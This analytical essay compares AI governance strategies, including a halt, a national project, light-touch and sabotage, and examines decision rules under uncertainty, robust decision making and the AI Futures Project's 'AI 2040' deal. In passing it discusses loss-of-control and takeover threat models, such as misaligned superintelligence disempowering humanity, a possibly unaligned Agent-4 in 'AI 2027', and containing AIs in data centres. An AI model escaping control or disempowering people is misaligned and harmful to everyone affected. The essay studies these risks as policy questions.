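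## Comparing governance approaches across several futures

Researchers can use a set of futures to compare whole approaches to governing AI, such as seeking a treaty, starting a national programme or leaving companies alone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team compared four scenarios, each with a different approach, and concluded that the world should prepare to halt frontier AI development by international agreement. They also used the scenarios to organise about 400 research questions, hoping that other researchers would take some of them up.

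### Four scenarios that are also strategies

In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They later use it to stop frontier development and deployment, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to proceed safely. In *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to use it to control AI development everywhere. In *Light-Touch*, private companies keep developing AI with little government interference, much as they did in 2025. In *Threat of Sabotage*, the great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to attack each other's projects, a situation that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

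Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. They define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity, and bad lock-in as the world getting stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
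| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Off Switch and Halt does at least as well as every other scenario on all four risks, so if the ratings are right, it comes first however a reader weighs the risks. Barnett and Scher say the ratings are their own analysis and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They did not use a model, a survey or outside judges to produce them.

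Each of Barnett and Scher's scenarios is a way for governments to respond to AI, so rating the scenarios means rating strategies. GO-Science left new British policy out of its futures so that departments could test policies against them. Barnett and Scher's scenarios don't allow this, because they don't hold other conditions fixed while the strategy changes. They don't show how a halt would fare if China refused to join, or how Light-Touch would fare if alignment turned out to be easy.

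The table also seems to compare a halt that works with alternatives that may fail. The National Project's high rating for war reflects the chance that China reacts badly. An attempt at a halt could go badly too, if talks dragged on for years while both sides raced, or if one country signed and then cheated. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, but this doesn't seem to raise any of its risk ratings. If an attempt had a 30 percent chance of success and otherwise left the world in Light-Touch, seeking a halt would be much riskier than the top row suggests. It would still be better than settling for Light-Touch, unless the attempt did harm, for instance by making companies rush to finish before a ban.

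### What a sceptic would change

Barnett and Scher give reasons for rejecting each alternative. A National Project has to keep its lead, keep its technology away from terrorists, avoid war, avoid building misaligned AI, and turn its advantage into lasting control without anyone seizing power at home. They have seen no credible story in which Light-Touch stays stable, because governments will want more say over a technology so important to their security. They also expect companies to release capable models openly, which would help people trying to make biological weapons. Threat of Sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it.

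Much of the argument rests on the premise that alignment is very hard and that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher refer readers elsewhere for arguments supporting this premise. In an appendix, they list it among the main points readers may disagree with, along with the political and technical feasibility of a halt, the weakness of defensive technology, and the claim that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. They think China building superintelligence first would be about as bad as the United States doing so, because the AI would probably be misaligned in either case.

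Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would lower the loss-of-control ratings for the National Project and Light-Touch, and would care much more about which country builds superintelligence first. That makes a National Project more attractive to American officials. But the National Project's ratings for war and lock-in would stay high, since an obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power.

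Even if a sceptic changed every loss-of-control rating to low, the halt would still do at least as well as the other scenarios in every column. The sceptic's real objection is that the columns omit the medical and economic benefits that a decades-long moratorium would delay. Barnett and Scher mention this delay as a drawback but don't rate it. If a fifth column rated lost benefits, the halt would no longer come first in every column, and readers would have to decide how much extra risk of war or misuse to accept in return for faster progress.

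Barnett and Scher's case for building the Off Switch needs fewer premises than their case for using it. Countries could build the means to stop dangerous projects without agreeing on whether they will ever need a long halt, and the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists. Barnett and Scher accept that building it would have drawbacks, including some risk that a government abuses the system for authoritarian ends. But an option that people can decline to use is much easier to defend across many futures than a moratorium.

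The ranking may matter less for choosing a research topic than another part of their report, where they mark the scenarios in which each important question would be useful. Trends in the compute that frontier systems need, for example, matter in all four, so a researcher can study them without knowing which scenario is coming.

Treating approaches as rivals can also hide ways to combine them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that can build on one another. Governments would require companies to report large training runs and data centres. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check each country's rules. Under a chip treaty, only countries that pass the check could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint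 project. Governments can begin with domestic reporting before they know whether the joint project will be possible.

All four institutions depend on the assumption that frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that they would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made that assumption false. A government that pursued all four would therefore have less protection against surprise than it might think.

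### Choosing without probabilities

A cleaner comparison keeps the futures separate from the approaches. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to put most of its effort into seeking an international agreement, regulating companies at home, or building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It considers three futures. In the first, rival governments are willing to make a deal. In the second, they are not, and AI advances quickly. In the third, AI advances slowly. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

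| Approach | Deal possible | Rivalry | Slow progress | Worst payoff | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Domestic regulation | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Resilience | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5 |

The last three columns correspond to three decision rules that people can use without agreeing on probabilities. Under the *best worst case* rule (maximin), the best approach is the one with the highest minimum payoff. This is resilience, whose payoff is never below 4. Resilience is also best under the *equal weights* rule, which treats every future as equally likely and ranks approaches by their average payoff.

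Under the *smallest maximum regret* rule, an option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. If a deal is possible, the best payoff is 10, so resilience has a regret of 5 and domestic regulation a regret of 7. Agreement has a regret of 4 both under rivalry, where the best payoff is 5, and with slow progress, where it is 6. Its largest regret is therefore 4, the smallest of the three, so the rule selects agreement. Someone who follows this rule wants to avoid finding out later that another choice would have been much better. The ministry would regret missing a rare chance for a treaty more than wasting a few years on diplomacy.

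Now suppose an official persuades the ministry that no deal will ever be possible, so it drops the future in which a deal can be reached. Agreement still has a regret of 4 in each of the other two futures, but the largest regret for regulation and for resilience falls to 1. Agreement's maximum regret goes from the smallest of the three to by far the largest. Resilience also loses its lead, because domestic regulation now has the better worst case, 5 against 4, and the same average. The payoffs haven't changed, and the choice of which futures to include affected the result more than the choice of rule.

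Equal weights are especially easy to manipulate, because they depend on how finely someone divides the futures. If the ministry splits "deal possible" into a deal after an accident and a deal after a threat of war, with the same payoffs in both, the average for agreement rises to 5.75 and agreement beats resilience. The ministry has raised the chance of a deal from a third to a half without noticing, even though nothing about the world has changed. The other two rules don't have this problem, since a duplicate future changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret.

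Ranking options by their largest regret has a weakness too, because the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the ministry adds a national AI project that pays 9 under rivalry and nothing otherwise. The project does worst by all three rules, but it raises the best payoff under rivalry from 5 to 9. Agreement's largest regret becomes 8, while resilience's stays at 5, so resilience now wins. An advocate could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the list.

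Which approach is best can also depend on how the analyst measures regret. Lempert and colleagues suggest sometimes dividing the regret in each future by the best payoff available in that future, because falling $100 short matters more when the best result was $200 than when it was $1 million. On this measure, the largest regret is 80 percent for agreement, 70 percent for domestic regulation and 50 percent for resilience, so resilience is again the best choice.

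The statistician Leonard Savage found faults in the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and in a group it doesn't account for how many people hold a view. Participants can also manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures.

The best-worst-case rule compares approaches only by their lowest payoffs. This makes sense if the worst outcome is unbearable, but otherwise it can lead people to give up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss.

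Every decision rule has at least some of these problems, so it helps to ask what someone would have to believe to choose differently. If the ministry splits the remaining probability evenly between rivalry and slow progress, agreement has a higher average than resilience only when the chance of a deal is above about 41 percent, a threshold similar to the break-even probability. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 30 percent should therefore make the same choice, even though their estimates differ greatly.

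### Robust decision making

An analyst can check three futures by hand. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for problems with many more futures, and they recommend simulating hundreds to millions of them. The analyst proposes a policy, uses a computer to search for conditions under which it fails, revises the policy to handle those conditions, and then searches again. A good result is a policy with small regret across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values.

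Such an analysis has four ingredients. For a treaty that limits training runs, they might be:

- uncertainties outside the governments' control, such as how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs
- actions that governments can take, such as sending inspectors or registering chips
- relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer simulation
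- measures of success, such as the number of years before someone can cheat undetected

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips when the treaty begins. Inspectors can find any cluster of more than 5,000 chips, and nobody can link smaller clusters together. If the number of chips needed halves every year, it falls below 5,000 after a little over four years, and a government can then cheat undetected. If the number falls by a factor of six a year, cheating becomes possible after about 20 months. For the treaty to work for five years, the number must fall by a factor of less than about 1.8 a year, or less than about 2.9 if a dangerous run needs a million chips at the start. An official can use these limits without knowing which rate is most likely.

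The analyst would next revise the treaty. Lowering the limit every year wouldn't help, because inspectors still couldn't find clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Registering each new chip at the factory might help, since a government would then have to explain any that went missing. The revised treaty would fail if enough unregistered chips already existed, so the analyst would search again, this time also varying the number of old chips.

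Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They began with policies that added a fixed amount to the rate at which economies reduce pollution per unit of output. A slight increase looked excellent in three familiar futures, with a regret of no more than 0.1 percent in each. But they then searched more widely and found many futures in which it did badly by the standards of people who cared about the environment or poorer countries. No other fixed increase did well in every future either.

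Lempert and colleagues next tried policies that set milestones and adjusted the effort to reach them. These did better, but the computer still found futures in which they failed. The final version, Safety Valve, set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, subject to limits on cost. It did well in nearly all the futures. They then worked out how likely the remaining few would have to be for another policy to have a better expected result. They used probabilities only at this last stage, when few uncertainties were left.

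They also asked colleagues to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, then tested the policy against those. They think the method is most vulnerable when the futures aren't varied enough. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, because an analyst can examine any future that turns out to be decisive and remove it if it proves implausible. The ministry that dropped "deal possible" at the start, by contrast, excluded a future before testing whether it mattered.

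Safety Valve did well because it could adapt to events, and the ministry could try something similar. It could put most of its effort into resilience, keep a draft treaty and inspection methods ready, and switch to negotiation if rival governments became willing. Suppose this plan scores 8 if a deal is possible, 4 under rivalry and 5 with slow progress. Its average is 5.7, its largest regret is 2, and its worst score equals that of resilience alone. These scores are invented, however, and may flatter the mixed plan. A real ministry might notice the opportunity too late, or spread its staff so thinly that it did neither job well.

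### Attempts to apply it to AI

Supporters of robust decision making have proposed using it for AI governance. One proposal is to simulate governments, companies and citizens as actors with their own goals, then run tens of thousands of futures to see when a policy fails. Another is to publish a free model that research groups can adapt to their proposals, perhaps with the help of a consultancy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about policy without running a simulation. It recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their response, and designing rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

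Nobody seems to have completed a full analysis of this kind for an AI policy, but there is related work. Rich Girven describes 52 sessions of a two-hour exercise at RAND, each based on one of nine crisis scenarios involving AGI. Players can discover problems that a programmer wouldn't have thought to include, but they can't test a policy under thousands of combinations of conditions. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* describes a policy simulator that Jonas, Echo and colleagues were developing, which had not yet produced findings about any policy.

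Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closer to mapping where an approach fails, using mathematics instead of a search through simulations. They ask whether two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without government intervention. If they would, Light-Touch would be much safer. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

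Fudenberg and Koh look for stable outcomes (equilibria), in which neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. When it is very high, racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so the companies could end up doing either.

The simplest case shows what restraint costs. Suppose the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets. Two evenly matched companies are then better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever only if

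λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the yearly rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow when they race. If profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the companies give up about 10 percentage points of growth by holding back. The risk of disaster would have to be at least about 10 percent a year to make that worthwhile. The companies count only their own lost profits, so they might keep racing at a level of risk that everyone else would find intolerable.

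Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Requiring companies to disclose their internal capabilities would help most when the danger is high enough to make restraint attractive but each company suspects the other of cheating. It would do little if both companies thought the danger was small.

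The hardest part of applying robust decision making to AI is building the simulation. Engineers planning a reservoir know roughly how water behaves, but nobody has an accepted model of how the Chinese government would respond to a chip register. Lempert and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that the simulation only has to produce a range of plausible futures varied enough to challenge the policies. It doesn't need to predict anything, and adding more detail won't make prediction possible when the future is unpredictable.

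But the simulation still has to include the choices that people want to compare. Lempert and colleagues couldn't assess investment in education or scientific research because the simulation they used included neither. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's model has no government, so nobody could use it as it stands to compare a treaty with domestic regulation.

There are practical difficulties too. Small research groups may not have the staff time to learn the method. If many of them adapted the same model, they would share its mistakes, whereas groups that work separately tend to make different ones. A policy that adjusts to events needs early warning of them, but companies and governments often keep that information secret.

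Even a crude model might be useful for discussion. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that this family of methods can repair broken conversations between policy experts, decision-makers and the public. People work out solutions together and consider several models, so they don't have to agree first on which is right. Supporters of a treaty and of domestic regulation could at least find out which assumption divides them.

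### Anthropic's three cases

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, instead divides possible futures by how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. No government or company can choose that difficulty, so these scenarios are better suited to testing strategies than Barnett and Scher's.

In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers come from misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic said it would then help people benefit from AI sooner and might do more to advise policymakers. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so the company would concentrate on finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control an AI that is broadly more intelligent than people. Anthropic would then gather evidence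 of this and try to persuade the world not to build such systems. If the situation were slightly less hopeless, it might instead support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

Anthropic called its mix of research for these cases a "portfolio approach" and gave no official probabilities. One of its researchers said at the time that views within the company averaged out to roughly equal weights across the possibilities, since there was little evidence either way. The company still put more work into the easier cases because it thought it could make more progress there, for example by raising the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 30 percent.

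Anthropic added a rule similar to choosing the approach with the best worst case. It said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. This evidence might arrive very late, because the most pessimistic scenarios could look exactly like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

A portfolio works well for research, because a company can assign some people to each case, but less well for the decision to build frontier models, which has consequences in all three cases at once. Building them does little harm in an optimistic scenario, but in a pessimistic one it could bring the catastrophe closer and push rivals to move faster. Critics argued that Anthropic had no good answer to this. Anthropic argued for building them because some dangers appear only in near-human-level systems, and convincing evidence of danger would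 have to come from large models. This argument is reasonable if the evidence comes in time and governments act on it, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in believing it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Anthropic had said it might support something similar in a nearly pessimistic scenario. His call doesn't show that the company believed it was in that scenario, since slowing down could also help in an intermediate one.

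### Resilience when experts disagree

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control. They call this their median outcome and admit they could be wrong. Because experts disagree about AI's future, they advise making resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risks and treating the reduction of uncertainty as a major goal in itself. Resilience could include better-defended computer networks, faster detection of disease outbreaks and hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack.

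Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. In that case, they expect familiar harms such as inequality. For example, a government that allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI might end up protecting those companies' profits while doing little for safety.

In the earlier table's terms, they are saying that a halt could have a very large regret, while resilience is useful in almost any future. Better network security helps whether attackers use superhuman AI or ordinary software. Someone who cannot tell whether AI will advance quickly or slowly therefore has a good reason to start with resilience.

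Barnett and Scher would dispute how well resilience works in the worst futures, because they think defences will often be inadequate, particularly against biological weapons, and recovery from extinction is impossible. Suppose the ministry adds a fourth future, in which a company will lose control of a superintelligent system unless an agreement prevents it. In that future, the payoffs are 6 for agreement, 1 for domestic regulation and 0 for resilience. Across all four futures, agreement now has the best average payoff, 4.75, and the smallest maximum regret, 4. Resilience has the lowest worst-case payoff.

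The two sides disagree mainly about whether that fourth future belongs in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor left it out because they considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and rejected scenarios of very sudden progress. Resilience is therefore a good compromise between people who disagree about how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a much weaker one between people who disagree about extinction. The two sides could still support some of the same measures, such as monitoring large AI projects, which would reduce uncertainty and also be part of an Off Switch.

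The dispute is also about how much warning people will get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because better methods change society only after companies turn them into products and people adopt those products, and each step can happen only so fast. In the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and people spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

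They don't claim that progress will stop there, and admit they don't know what comes next. They think people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once this one has arrived. But Barnett and Scher expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster. If Barnett and Scher are right, a government that waited for the first stage before planning for the second might not have time to build an Off Switch.

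## Testing one proposal by writing out how it would succeed

Barnett and Scher rated a successful halt but did not describe how governments would get there. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which challenged everyone with a plan for advanced AI to try to describe, in plausible detail, a future in which that plan makes the world better. If the writer cannot plausibly continue the scenario past some point, the plan probably has a weakness there. More detail is better, but even a one-page scenario is better than none. The group calls this scenario scrutiny, as distinct from scenario planning, which explores many futures to prepare for each.

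### What goes wrong in the writing

Writing out how a proposal would succeed can show that it has almost no content. A story about "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, has to specify which countries take part, who decides on the next training run and what happens when the countries disagree. A supporter who can't supply these details is offering what the AI Futures Project calls an applause light, an appeal to values that nobody opposes.

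Writing out how a proposal would succeed also exposes bad analogies. People who lost work to earlier machines mostly found new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain office workers whom AGI replaces. To write a story in which this plan works, the writer has to decide which jobs those workers take. They might move into manual trades, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The writer then has to estimate how many such jobs exist, and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics, allowing robots to take the manual jobs too.

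Other plans don't cover what happens after they succeed. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do next if it had a year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth until its lead ran out. These are very different policies, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which one to follow.

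A plan may also need somebody to act against their own interests for no stated reason. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an AI safety agreement whose author forgets that the countries signing it wanted to race and will probably look for ways out of it. Another plan may contradict itself or its author's predictions. The group found such a contradiction in its own draft, in which the United States and China paused AI development before anyone had built the technology to verify the pause.

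The last weakness is that the proposal may miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control, or shut Agent-4 down and lose its lead. A law that makes developers pay for harm might have prevented some careless product launches earlier, but it is hard to see how it would change this decision.

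Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reject that story and write another, in which courts and companies survive the harm and the threat of having to pay damages makes developers careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this. The two sides would then argue about which future is more likely, which is better than arguing about whether liability sounds sensible.

### Two questions to keep asking

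The writer keeps asking what happens next and, at each step, whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces.

Suppose a scenario has the United States and China cap the size of training runs in 2030. Each government would probably then tell its researchers to get more out of runs below the cap. If they succeed, the cap no longer limits dangerous AI, so the writer has to extend the treaty to cover research on algorithms. Inspectors would then need to read the research, and companies would try to keep trade secrets from them, which the writer also has to address. The story can continue once nobody has an obviously better move, or once the writer has explained why somebody isn't making it. People do miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, but the writer should say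 so openly when the story relies on it.

A third kind of question is what would happen if an assumption changed. The AI Futures Project suggests asking about cases where alignment is much harder than expected, the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator, or progress is slow enough for China to build its own supply of chips.

### Why passing is not enough

The group regards passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. It compares a policy proposal to a bid for a construction contract. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a firm that submits no blueprint, but a blueprint alone doesn't win the contract. Opposite policies can both pass the test because each can have a plausible success story. In one story a treaty prevents a catastrophe, and in another alignment turns out to be easy and unregulated companies cure many diseases.

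The test also suits grand plans better than small improvements, which may do some good without changing the scenario's outcome. For a small proposal, the AI Futures Project advises adding the policy to the future the writer thinks most likely. If nothing changes, the writer looks for a future in which the policy matters, then asks how likely that future is and how much they had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to reach it.

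A writer who expects events to resemble *AI 2027* might need to make three changes to that scenario before the liability law matters: AI progress slows, the first serious harm is one that a court can trace to a company, and the court rules before the next generation of models arrives. If each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the law matters in about one future in eight. By the break-even reasoning that applies to research projects, that could be more than enough to justify a law that takes few resources to pursue, but it would be a poor basis for an entire strategy.

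The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have other drawbacks. A story follows a single path, so it can't easily include a sentence such as "with 38 percent probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers also can't tell which details the argument depends on, and may attack one that doesn't matter. A busy official needs a short list of recommendations instead of a story. Writers may also become more confident in a future merely because they have described it. The group's main remedy is to favour policies that would work in many other futures and to write several scenarios with different starting points.

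### AI 2040 and its deal

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a full-length test of its own advice. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write the new scenario, explains the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design or make them. They then trace existing chips through customer records and the power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. Finally, they move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that a government that hid the other 1.5 percent for a secret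 project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

In the plan, private companies keep developing AI under a ceiling on capabilities, which the United States and China raise together. All AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI roughly as capable as the greatest human experts. Billions of copies then work on alignment inside data centres they cannot escape. Each country also places some of its data centres where the other could destroy them, so that a country that breaks the deal loses its computing power. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

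In the launch announcement for *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario as what they think should happen, not what will. The scenario's introduction clarifies that adopting the plan is a recommendation, but the effects that follow are predictions. Alexander explains that America is wise in the scenario because the writers decided it would be, while every other country behaves believably and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests.

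In places, it is still hard to tell which parts of the story are goals and which the writers included for realism. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, complained about this. For example, many democracies help steer AI in the story, which could be a predicted result of the deal or an extra piece of luck. The writers published a separate list of assumptions to help, but concede they wish they had separated the goals from the realistic details better.

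They also compare Plan A with four other courses the United States could take, which the blogger Zvi summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Fights China, sabotaging rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead on caution, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
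| S | Shuts down development altogether |

Plan S is close to the halt that Barnett and Scher recommend. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to it but expects governments would be hard to persuade and the agreement would not last. Nate Soares, who supports a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks attempting it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

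According to Timewell, a Japanese business site, the writers give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and Plan D a 25 to 50 percent chance. The low figure for Plan A is mostly an estimate of whether governments will take the advice, so it is not a good reason to reject the plan. A doctor can sensibly recommend exercise to a patient who probably won't do any. It would be a much more serious problem if the plan had a low chance of success even after governments adopted it.

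The comparison is also uneven. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and would like a large set of competing scenarios. Until those exist, readers are comparing a plan whose supporters spent a year solving its problems with summaries of plans those same people oppose. Supporters of Plan B or Plan D might also find solutions if they wrote scenarios for their plans.

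### The technology that wasn't there

The method's clearest success came during drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that each side would need to check on the other, and that much of the equipment for doing so didn't exist. They then added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier year, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. They say this also changed which policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

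A story can support a framing choice well by setting a deadline, as the date in *AI 2040* does and Scher and Thiergart's attack story did not. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and by Scher and Thiergart's estimates, chips that report their own location would take longer. Governments that want a deal in 2029 therefore have to start preparing the technology several years earlier, however unlikely the deal is.

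Anyone who had read Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report could have worked this out without writing a story. But *AI 2040* was written by people who know the subject well, and they still noticed the gap only when they had to put events in order.

Writing out how a proposal would succeed can reveal a gap without closing it. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario still goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting for the world's AI chips in about three years.

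### Would the two countries sign?

Most published criticism of the plan concerns politics. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of the test. A writer who wants to know if a deal would work once an American president sought it may take the president's decision as given, but can't then use the story to show that a president would seek it. Political support also has to last. Between 2029 and 2040 the deal must survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, as well as Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres.

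The writers do claim that their account of China's side is realistic. They argue that China is losing the race, shares the fear of losing control, and would gain from an enforced tie. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, replied that this amounts to saying China will like the plan because the plan fixes everything. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) restates the argument that the present course is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as American AI improves.

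A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), doubts that China's leaders will accept the agreement. Its author put the American lead in AI models at about eight months and was unsure whether it would grow, whether it would bring American dominance, or whether Chinese leaders would believe that it would. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. If its leaders expect the country to keep rising, they might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a decline.

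One of the scenario's writers conceded in reply that the argument is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the writer added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind gains most from one.

That answer helps less than it seems to, because both countries must accept the same deal. Friedman argues that the United States would refuse the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. If so, no terms exist that both would accept. Zvi agrees that such terms would be difficult to find, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed, and that the gains from this one could be enormous.

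Neither side can settle this with a story, but the dispute does raise the more precise question of whether any division of chips, research and future wealth would leave both governments better off than racing.

### Would the deal last?

Friedman also reports the project's estimate of about a 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is roughly 6 percent a year, and the agreement has slightly less than an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040.

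A deal that may well fail can still be worth making, but that depends partly on what happens if it fails. Forethought, a research group, raises this problem in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal holds back software while the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal breaks down, all those chips are available for a much faster intelligence explosion.

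Suppose humanity has a 60 percent chance of a good outcome without a deal, 90 percent if a deal lasts and 40 percent if it breaks. If the deal has a 48 percent chance of breaking, signing gives a 66 percent chance of a good outcome (0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 40), which is better than not signing. Signing would be worse than not signing if the chance of a good outcome after a break were below about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Forethought's objection is more damaging than the 48 percent chance of a break alone. The scenario's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would destroy the compute before anyone could exploit it.

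*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this threat would be unstable. Radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, and both sides know it. No comparable signal exists for dangerous AI, so the trigger would depend on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. A country that relied less on AI than its rival might also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage.

The same review finds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and China gives way. Asking what happens next would have been useful here, because governments considering such a treaty would want to know how disputes would be settled before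 they made their economies vulnerable to each other. The writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than today's situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure.

A narrower question is whether China would cheat on the deal. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert Chinese project succeeds at under 10 percent in its scenario and concludes that China wouldn't try. The low probability alone doesn't establish this. If success is worth 100 to China and the chance is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile unless the loss from failure exceeds about 11. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also objected that China might sign and cheat because the deal slows America down, whether or not the secret project works. Since the deal would slow China's open projects too, this holds only if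 China minds the delay much less than America does. The equilibrium question therefore has to cover the decision to sign as well as the later decision to cheat.

### Costs that the story brings out

The AI Futures Project says scrutiny often reveals side effects that a plan's supporters had not admitted. Critics found a large one in *AI 2040*. Auditors would monitor AI data centres by tapping their network connections, so if most work and politics come to depend on AI, governments could in principle read almost everything. The plan would let consumers use some computing power that keeps no record of their requests, but by the review's calculation from the plan's caps, this would be 100,000 chips' worth, a millionth of the 100 billion chips' worth with no such protection.

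Krier argues that network taps and the power to shut down most computing would give the state tools for repression, and that the inspection system detects countries that break the deal but doesn't detect governments that abuse it. The writers answered that the American government can already look inside data centres and commandeer companies, and that public research would let everyone see what only officials can see now. Their point about openness holds for the research but much less for private conversations. An installed tap is also easier to misuse than a legal power that nobody has exercised.

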